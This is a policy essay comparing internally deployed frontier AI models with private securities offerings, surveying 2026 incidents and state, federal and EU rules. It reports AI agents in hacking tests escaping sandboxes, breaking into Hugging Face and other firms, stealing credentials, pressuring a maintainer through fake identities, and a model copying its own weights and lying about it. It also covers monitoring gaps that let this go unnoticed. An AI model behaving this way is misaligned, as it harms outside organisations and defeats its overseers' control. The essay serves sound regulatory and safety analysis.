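# Regulating AI models used only inside their developer: lessons from private and public securities offerings

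## Private offerings, public offerings and models kept inside the company

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually use a new one for their own research and software work before they sell it, which researchers call internal deployment. Most legal duties on AI developers, such as publishing safety information, begin when a model goes on sale, so the strongest models can be in use for months while few of those duties apply. This gap became hard to ignore in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models being tested internally got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

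US securities law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1930s. A company must disclose a great deal about itself before offering shares to the public, but not before selling them to a few selected investors. The law then has to stop those privately sold shares from reaching the public market without adequate disclosure. No statute applies these rules to AI models, but anyone drafting a rule for internal models can still learn from them, because securities regulators have spent some ninety years deciding which offerings count as "private" and seeing how people try to get around those decisions.

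### How a private sale stays private

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register every offer and sale of securities with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or find an exemption that covers it, according to the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024). To register, the company files disclosures about its business, finances and management, and buyers receive much of this in a document called the prospectus.

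A single line in the U.S. Code's *Exempted transactions* section exempts private placements from registration. It covers "transactions by an issuer not involving any public offering", where the issuer is the company whose securities are on sale. The SEC's guidance, *Private Placements* (2024), sets out conditions on the buyers. They must either know enough about finance to judge the investment or be able to bear the loss. They must also have access to the kind of information found in a prospectus and agree not to resell to the public. Public advertising is generally incompatible with the exemption. The more buyers there are, and the more remote their relationship to the company's management, the harder it is to call the sale private. An offer to even one unsuitable person can put the whole offering in breach. These conditions rest on the Supreme Court's 1953 decision in the Ralston Purina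 case, in which the Court asked whether the people receiving the offer could fend for themselves.

Rule 506(b) gives companies raising money more certainty through a safe harbour, a set of conditions that guarantee exemption from registration to any company that meets them. A company may raise any amount from any number of accredited investors (mostly institutions, and people above set levels of income or wealth) and from up to 35 other buyers who understand the risks of the investment. It may not advertise the offering. Within 15 days of the first sale, it must file a short notice, Form D, so that the regulator has a record of the sale even though it is exempt.

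Suppose a robotics start-up sells 10,000 shares to an investor under this rule. The start-up publishes no prospectus and files its Form D. The investor now holds restricted securities, and her certificate will almost always carry a legend saying so, as the SEC's *Rule 144* (2013) explains. Two months later, a stranger offers her a good price for the shares. She can't rely on the start-up's exemption, which is available only to the issuer, as an article in The Practical Lawyer (2016) points out. She needs her own, and the obvious candidate is the exemption for "transactions by any person other than an issuer, underwriter, or dealer". But the Act's definition of an underwriter includes someone who buys from the issuer in order to distribute the shares to the public, and reselling after two months would make her look a lot like one.

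She has to wait until either the start-up registers the shares for resale or she meets the conditions of Rule 144, a safe harbour for resales that starts with a holding period of six months or a year. The start-up then consents to the removal of the legend, the transfer agent (the firm that keeps the register of shareholders) removes it, and she sells on the open market. Her buyer gets unrestricted shares. These limits on resale let the start-up use the exemption without turning it into an indirect public offering.

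The line between private and public investors is under review. On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comment on letting individuals qualify as accredited investors by holding a professional credential, such as an accountant's licence, or by passing an exam. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, would provide the exam. Some writers also propose FINRA as the model for an AI regulator. Individuals could then use knowledge instead of money to show that they don't need the protection of registration.

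### Models at work inside their developer

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' own recent figures on internal use. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from the mid-August figure of 3.1 that *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes from the company.

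Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges about its own figures. Its description of what Claude does is more informative. Claude reviews proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws, and runs experiments towards goals that researchers set. In April 2026 it shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Pistillo and colleagues describe agents at frontier companies producing training data and helping to test other models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

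*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons for a developer to keep its best model to itself for a while. The model can do the work of AI researchers, who are the scarcest labour a developer employs, and rivals cannot use a model that is not for sale. The paper could cite only scattered evidence, such as the six months that GPT-4 spent inside OpenAI before release. Better evidence came in September 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months.

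Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards. Before release, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Inside the company, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that the users are employees and the company controls the environment, so it can accept risks it would not accept with anonymous customers. Commercial pressure to add safeguards is also weaker, since no customer will complain.

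Access is wider inside the company because the work requires it. Outside customers use a model through a metered and logged interface. A model that helps build its successor may need to read the company's private code, write to parts of it and launch training runs. Employees with the right permissions can change the model's standing instructions or connect it to other internal systems.

It is uncertain how far any of this holds at a given company. Stix and colleagues called their own account speculative because outsiders have little insight into the companies. Some developers do run checks before internal use. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview for misaligned behaviour before giving staff wide access. It is well established that developers use helpful-only models internally, but a general claim that internal models are less safe would need evidence that is mostly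 held by the companies.

Legal duties usually start at release, a convention that comes from product regulation. Car makers crash-test cars before selling them because the buyer is the person most at risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, accepts that this approach suits AI to the extent that the danger comes from malicious users or mass adoption. The approach fails when a model can hurt people who never use it. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and a model acting as an agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR points out that society demands strong security for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology long before anyone deploys them.

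Release has practical merits as the event that triggers a duty. It happens publicly, on a known date, and leads to user reports, press coverage and outside research. Internal use has none of these advantages, and Kwon and Casper stress that internal systems change continuously, with no natural moment for an inspection. But relying on release limits what outsiders see. Third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, and developers' model reports cover individual models at public release. California and New York already require confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, so release is no longer the only trigger.

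### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same wording but add that the system must be in operation, which excludes tools still being built. Both definitions depend on who can use the model, so on a strict reading, giving access to even one outside customer ends the internal deployment.

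Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject this test. They define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These include AI research, machine-learning engineering, work on training data, model evaluations, safety research and the upkeep of core infrastructure. They argue that a model counts even if outsiders can buy it, because the public's main questions, about how much autonomy the model has and what controls surround it, are the same in either case. They use "unreleased models" for those that only the developer can use. Such models carry an extra danger, because outsiders can hardly judge what a thief would gain by stealing one.

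The two definitions give different results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff used it widely in the later stages of its development. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated that it let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI (Anthropic thought the true figure somewhat lower). While only Anthropic's staff were using it, the model was internally deployed under both definitions. Anthropic then gave outside organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software, and within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. This access ended the internal deployment under the exclusive-use definition, but not under the privileged-task definition, because Anthropic's engineers kept using the model for their own work. GPT-6 Astra's internal deployment also ended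 under the exclusive-use definition on 3 September 2026, the release date given by Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A model can also pass the exclusive-use test but fall outside the definition based on privileged tasks. Kwon and Casper worry about a company that uses a powerful in-house model to analyse its users' behaviour and tune its products to hold their attention. No outsider can use that model, but its task does not appear among the privileged ones. A finished model that the developer has not yet opened to its staff is hardly "deployed" under either definition, though a thief could still take it.

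The exclusive-use test has the worse loophole. A developer could leave the category by giving one friendly customer access, and unless the law also provides for limited release (access for a few chosen organisations under contract), the model's internal use would no longer be covered. The privileged-task test closes that loophole, but it also covers many models already on sale, because developers use their own products heavily, and it requires someone to judge when a task "materially" shapes the company's work.

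Securities law offers some support for regulating by use. The private placement exemption covers a transaction, and restricted status belongs to particular shares. An investor can hold one share from a private sale and another of the same class from the stock exchange, and only the first is restricted. By analogy, a rule could attach one set of duties to Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and another to customers' use of the same model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, comes close to this in its wording. It uses "internal AI use" to mean a developer's use of AI models in its own research, development and operations, which would probably also cover the model that studies user behaviour.

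### How the parts correspond

The comparison is weakest when it comes to whom the rules protect. Registration protects buyers, who choose to risk their own money, while much of the danger from an internal model falls on people who have not agreed to the risk and may not know the model exists. A leak also covers more than a resale does. A leak is any route by which access to a model, its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its outputs or its actions reach outsiders without a decision to release the model.

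| Securities | AI models | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Developer | Largely: each knows far more than outsiders do |
| Private buyer | Employee, or customer in a limited release | In doubt: the buyer bears the loss, while a model can harm bystanders |
| Private placement | Internal deployment | In doubt: a placement is a dated sale to someone else, while an internal model never changes hands |
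| Registration and prospectus | Safety information and outside testing at release | Largely, though a model can change after its report |
| Size limit that forces a company to register | Threshold in computing power or revenue | In doubt: size may track risk poorly |
| Legend and holding period | Contract terms and access controls | In doubt: waiting does not by itself make a model safer |
| Resale to the public | Leak | In doubt: a shareholder decides to sell, while a leak may come from theft or from an agent's own actions |
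| Form D notice to the SEC | Report to a regulator on internal use | In doubt: a regulator may have no independent way to learn which models exist |

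## How internal models reach people outside the company

Restricted shares usually reach the public when a holder sells them, but an internal model can get out by at least four routes. People with access can share it, someone can copy the weights, its outputs can end up in products the developer sells, and the model can act on other people's computers. The routes differ in who is exposed, whether anyone can undo the leak, and whether an outsider would ever find out. Almost everything on the public record for 2026 concerns the fourth route.

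### Shared access

Sharing access comes closest to an improper resale, because someone entitled to use the model lets in someone who isn't. In the best-known case, outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. The model was in limited release by then, but a contractor's account could give outsiders access to a purely internal model in the same way.

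Anyone the intruders decide to target is at risk. If the model is good at finding software flaws, that could be almost anyone who runs software. Because the model never leaves the developer's servers, the developer can undo much of the leak by closing the accounts, but the intruders keep whatever they have already made or learned. Outsiders are unlikely to notice the leak because the evidence is in the access logs of the developer and its vendors.

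### Copied weights

Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, logs or account controls. A rival, a government or an employee might steal the weights, or the model might copy itself. In a test by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server and then lied about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*).

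Theft of an internal model exposes more people than any other kind of leak and is the hardest to undo, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy or switch it off. A careful thief would also keep the theft secret, so outsiders might learn of it only when someone used the model against them.

None of the 2026 disclosures discussed below reports stolen weights. OpenAI still controlled the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so it could shut the model down, though doing so took time. By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped all work that used the model's family and locked down the weights. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which it had missed earlier.

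### Outputs in other products

Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* notes that OpenAI made GPT-4o mini from GPT-4o this way. Internal agents also write product code and produce training data. A flaw in an internal model can therefore reach the public through a model or product that passed its own release checks, even though nobody decided to release the internal model itself.

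Here the product's customers are exposed. The developer can replace any bad code it finds, but it can't easily remove the influence of bad training data and may have to retrain the model. OpenAI seems to have taken this risk seriously after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 25 July it halted training and use of the internal model and other models derived from it.

Outsiders occasionally notice when one model repeats another's outputs. When xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, the chatbot refused some requests by citing OpenAI's use policy. An xAI engineer blamed ChatGPT text that the company had accidentally scraped from the web. People recognised the wording because they had used ChatGPT, but they would struggle to recognise the habits of an internal model they had never seen.

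Outsiders can distil a model too. Google reported that attackers had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times, trying to clone it. Outsiders need access to a model to distil it, so they can't do this to an internal model until someone shares an account or the developer begins a limited release.

Of the four routes, this one is the hardest to call a leak. The developer means to sell the product, and if all code written by an internal model counted as a leak, so would most of what some developers now ship. A workable rule would probably have to single out the cases where a model passes on its abilities or flaws through training.

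### Actions on outside systems: the Hugging Face intrusion

A model can also harm outsiders even if its weights never leave the developer. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, it puts at risk that company, its users and anyone else whose accounts or machines it uses along the way. The developer can stop the agent, and the victim can rebuild its servers and change its passwords, but neither can ensure that the copied data stays private.

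The first cases of 2026 were minor, and Nolan describes two of them. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early internal version of Mythos had escaped its test environment, as it had been told to try to do, and emailed a researcher. In May, OpenAI said that an internal model had posted test results on the public site GitHub instead of using an internal chat channel as instructed.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was much more serious. It happened while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal-only research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had called the main model involved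 a "pre-release model". A week later it corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Only a few staff had used it, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Duties that begin at release would never have applied to such a model.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the company opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not grasp how significant the agents' actions were, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

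The agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose. It suggested that the system was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model with downloadable weights. The main attacking model was neither, and Hugging Face had no way of knowing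 it existed.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to the agents, but only because they had also attacked its own systems. They had read 956 secrets stored there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. This activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which pointed to a single incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the disallowed internet access.

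OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. It had been monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but it had not been monitoring these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

### Anthropic, Google and the UK institute

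OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment from an outside evaluator, Irregular. It was connected to the internet by mistake, but Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that it was not. The three models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

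In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company unconnected to the exercise, and the model then used that company's credentials. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

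Google's three cases also occurred in tests run by Irregular, in May. A Gemini model got into the systems of three companies and stopped once it had identified them as real. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. It had judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). In a statement quoted in *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google said it had made sure the companies knew and that the incidents had done no damage.

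Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) published it on 4 August. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, adds Meta to the list in its incident database entry *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). Much of this knowledge seems to have passed along a single chain. Hugging Face's detection helped OpenAI identify its own part, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic alerted Irregular, which informed other developers.

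The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In one run, an agent used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*), and the institute knows of no harm to anyone.

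The model acted from a government tester's machines from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. The institute had no live monitoring designed for the exercise and discovered the activity through unusual data transfers. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, and told OpenAI, whose model was involved, six days later, on 3 August.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
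|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (first warning signs in late May) | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | Two after Anthropic's notices of 27 July; third not yet reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Google model at three companies | May | Late July | Date not published | 18 September |
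| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | Date not published | 29 July | Date not published | 4 August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in the UK institute's tests | 25–28 July | OpenAI on 3 August | Date not published | By 4 August |

### Leaks that nobody reported

This record includes only cases that were noticed and made public. Of the organisations whose systems the models entered, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion itself. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, until a competitor's announcement prompted a search. Google's cases were not in the news until about seven weeks after the company learned of them. To outsiders, a developer that has never searched its logs would look the same as one with no leaks, because neither would have anything to disclose.

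Attacks on real targets are also difficult to find in the logs of a hacking test, because they are rare and the logs are full of attacks that the model was supposed to make. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts their frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

The available figures can't be used to calculate a leak rate for internal models. About 8% of runs at the UK institute involved unsanctioned action, while Anthropic found roughly one affected run in 23,500. The institute had given its agents internet access and nearly impossible tasks, whereas Anthropic was searching a very large and mixed set of tests. Both figures come from exercises that instructed models to hack, often with safeguards removed. The agents that write code and run experiments inside these companies every day do different work under different controls,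 and no comparable public count exists for them.

The number of separate failures is unclear. Irregular says the incidents its customers disclosed came from a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents.

Developers' motives for disclosing may distort the record as well. A wish to show off powerful new products could influence which incidents they publish, and in how much detail. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the Hugging Face intrusion was a stunt of this kind. That is hard to believe, because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were involved.

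Shared access, stolen weights and outputs that reach the public through other products are the least documented leaks. This doesn't show that they are rare, because most of the evidence is in the developer's own records, and an outsider would usually depend on the developer to look for it and disclose it. By contrast, a model that breaks into another company leaves traces on that company's machines, where someone outside the developer may find them.

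## What current AI laws require of internal models

Developers hold most of the evidence about leaks, so what outsiders learn depends largely on what the law requires developers to report. As of December 2026, California is the only US state with a frontier AI law in force. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Two senators have proposed a federal law. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal models.

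### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

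California and New York require a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. The duty depends on deployment, which both laws define as letting a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The report must give the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The wording is nearly the same in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

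Giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can send an unreleased model to a testing firm without publishing anything. A limited release like Project Glasswing probably counts as deployment, because the outside organisations were using Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in software rather than to evaluate the model.

A model that stays inside the company never triggers a transparency report, but three other duties apply to its use.

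The first requirement is that large developers publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It describes procedures, so a reader could study it and still not know which internal models exist.

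Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. In California this goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to the Department of Financial Services. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A California developer can set that schedule itself, but a New York developer must agree on it with the regulator. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes them as part of the published transparency report, but neither statute requires developers to publish them.

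Every frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The states' reporting forms must record whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits all of these requirements. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A developer that expects its internal model to cause at most $100 million of damage therefore has no catastrophic risk to summarise.

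Penalties are small compared with the revenue of the companies covered. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### What "extensively" means

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper say it could refer to how long or how heavily staff use a model, how closely the model is tied into other systems, or how much the company relies on its outputs.

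A model's use can be extensive by one of these measures but not by another. Only a few OpenAI staff had used the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, so its use was not extensive by number of users. It may have been extensive by volume of activity, since Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions in the attack alone.

The missing definition of "extensively" probably matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest. The word qualifies only one item in the framework, the review that accompanies a decision. The quarterly summaries, the incident reports and the framework's item on internal risk apply however little the developer uses the model. The vagueness mainly affects when the review happens, because a company that expands a model's use a little each week may never think a review is due.

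New York's regulator could settle the question, as it has broad power to make rules under the Act. California's route is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

### Illinois adds an auditor

The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The act copies most of its definitions from California's law and, like that law, uses the word "extensively" without defining it.

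The framework and audit duties begin in 2028. The internal-use summaries have no later start date, so they are presumably required from when the Act takes effect in January 2027.

The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The audit covers the section of the Act that requires internal-use summaries, so an outsider will be able to check whether the developer sent them. However, much of the audit tests compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer that promises little about internal models will find it easier to pass.

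| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Public report when a third party gets the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
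| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will deploy and operate their models in those states and across the country. This is less certain for internal models. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A product sold nationwide easily meets that test, but a developer could train a model in another state, use it only there and stay outside New York's law.

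### The federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a federal evaluation programme under the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would forbid developers that did not comply to deploy a model.

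The bill defines deploying as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper consider a company that trains a very large model purely to automate its own research. The company would arguably have to take part, provided that such research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce. If it refused, the ban on deployment would have no effect, because the company was never going to deploy the model. Officials would also have to know about the model before they could ask for its weights.

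This fits badly with the bill's aims. The bill directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which are at least as likely to appear while a model is working inside the company with fewer safeguards as after its release.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

On 27 July 2026, Bailey (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the intrusion would not have triggered reporting under the laws of California, Illinois or New York, but he did not go through the definitions. He was right about New York and Illinois at the time because neither law was in force. But all three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, so the wording matters for both this case and future ones.

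**Access to the weights.** Under this heading, a developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. In this case, nobody stole the weights and nobody was hurt. The condition is surprising because a thief could copy a developer's most capable internal model, and the developer would not have to report it under this heading until the theft led to death or injury.

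**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which matches part of the definition, but the damage from the stolen credentials, data and code falls far short of $1 billion. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens, though one could argue that any harm counts once a risk of this type has begun to materialise.

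OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days, but loss of control, too, is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Gluck's comparison adds "loss of property" to the California version. That wording might have made the intrusion reportable, but it is not in the statute.

**Deceiving the developer.** The fourth definition covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no injury results. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

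The agents certainly subverted a control. Bailey reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in the software securing their test environment and used it to reach the internet. It is less clear that they deceived OpenAI, because exploiting a bug is not deception in the ordinary sense. Hugging Face found decoy activity meant to obscure what the agents were doing, but that was in the attack on Hugging Face, and the definition concerns deception of the developer. Posing as an authorised user with stolen credentials would fit the definition better. The agents had read secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, and the company's logs may show whether they used any to get past a control.

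OpenAI could also argue that the exception for evaluations applies, because the whole episode took place during one. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI designed this one to test whether models could exploit software flaws. The exception fits a test like Apollo Research's much better, in which Claude 3 Opus lied about copying itself.

If an agent finds unknown flaws and breaks into a company unaided, that is some evidence of increased catastrophic risk, because it suggests that a far more damaging attack is possible. The statutes don't specify how much evidence is enough or what baseline the increase is measured against.

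Bailey was probably right about the first three definitions, but he was too confident about the fourth. Whether the fourth applies under California's law depends mainly on what counts as deception, and OpenAI would be the first to decide that. If it filed a report, the public would not know, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. California's first annual summary of these reports is due from 1 January 2027 and will be anonymised.

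The state could still learn more from OpenAI's next quarterly summary if the company reassessed its internal risks after the intrusion. But no state requires developers to report a leak simply because an internal model has reached outsiders. These laws require the equivalent of a prospectus for public release and of a confidential filing for internal use, but they have no equivalent of securities law's limits on resale.

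### The argument over the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which a company builds by giving a model an interface, tools and connections. The Act applies to providers who place a system on the EU market or put it into service. For general-purpose models, the same provision mentions only placing on the market, so a model that is never placed on the market appears at first to fall outside the Act.

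Kwon and Casper describe how the Act could still cover internal models. Article 3(11) defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use", so a developer that gives its staff an internal coding agent has arguably put a system into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Almost any useful internal model needs tools and connections that make it part of a system, so this reading would cover most internal models in regular use.

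The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, to assess and reduce those risks. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, extends this work to "the entire model lifecycle", including development. It also requires developers to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model.

Recital 97 supports applying the Act to internal models with systemic risk, but it does not settle the question. Recitals help courts to interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves. This one says that the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.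 A developer could still cite the exception for internal processes. The Code's lifecycle duties do not settle the question either, because the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers.

Two exclusions in the EU AI Act support the argument that it does not cover internal models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Both reflect the principle in product law that the state regulates goods when they enter the market and mostly does not regulate how manufacturers develop them before then.

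Kwon and Casper answer that Article 2(8) covers the period before any deployment, so it stops applying once staff rely on the system for their work. They read Article 2(6) as protecting tools built for science, such as models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them. Using AI to speed up commercial product development would not qualify.

This reading is persuasive for an internal agent that writes production code every day, but less so for a prototype under test. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the matter "an open question".

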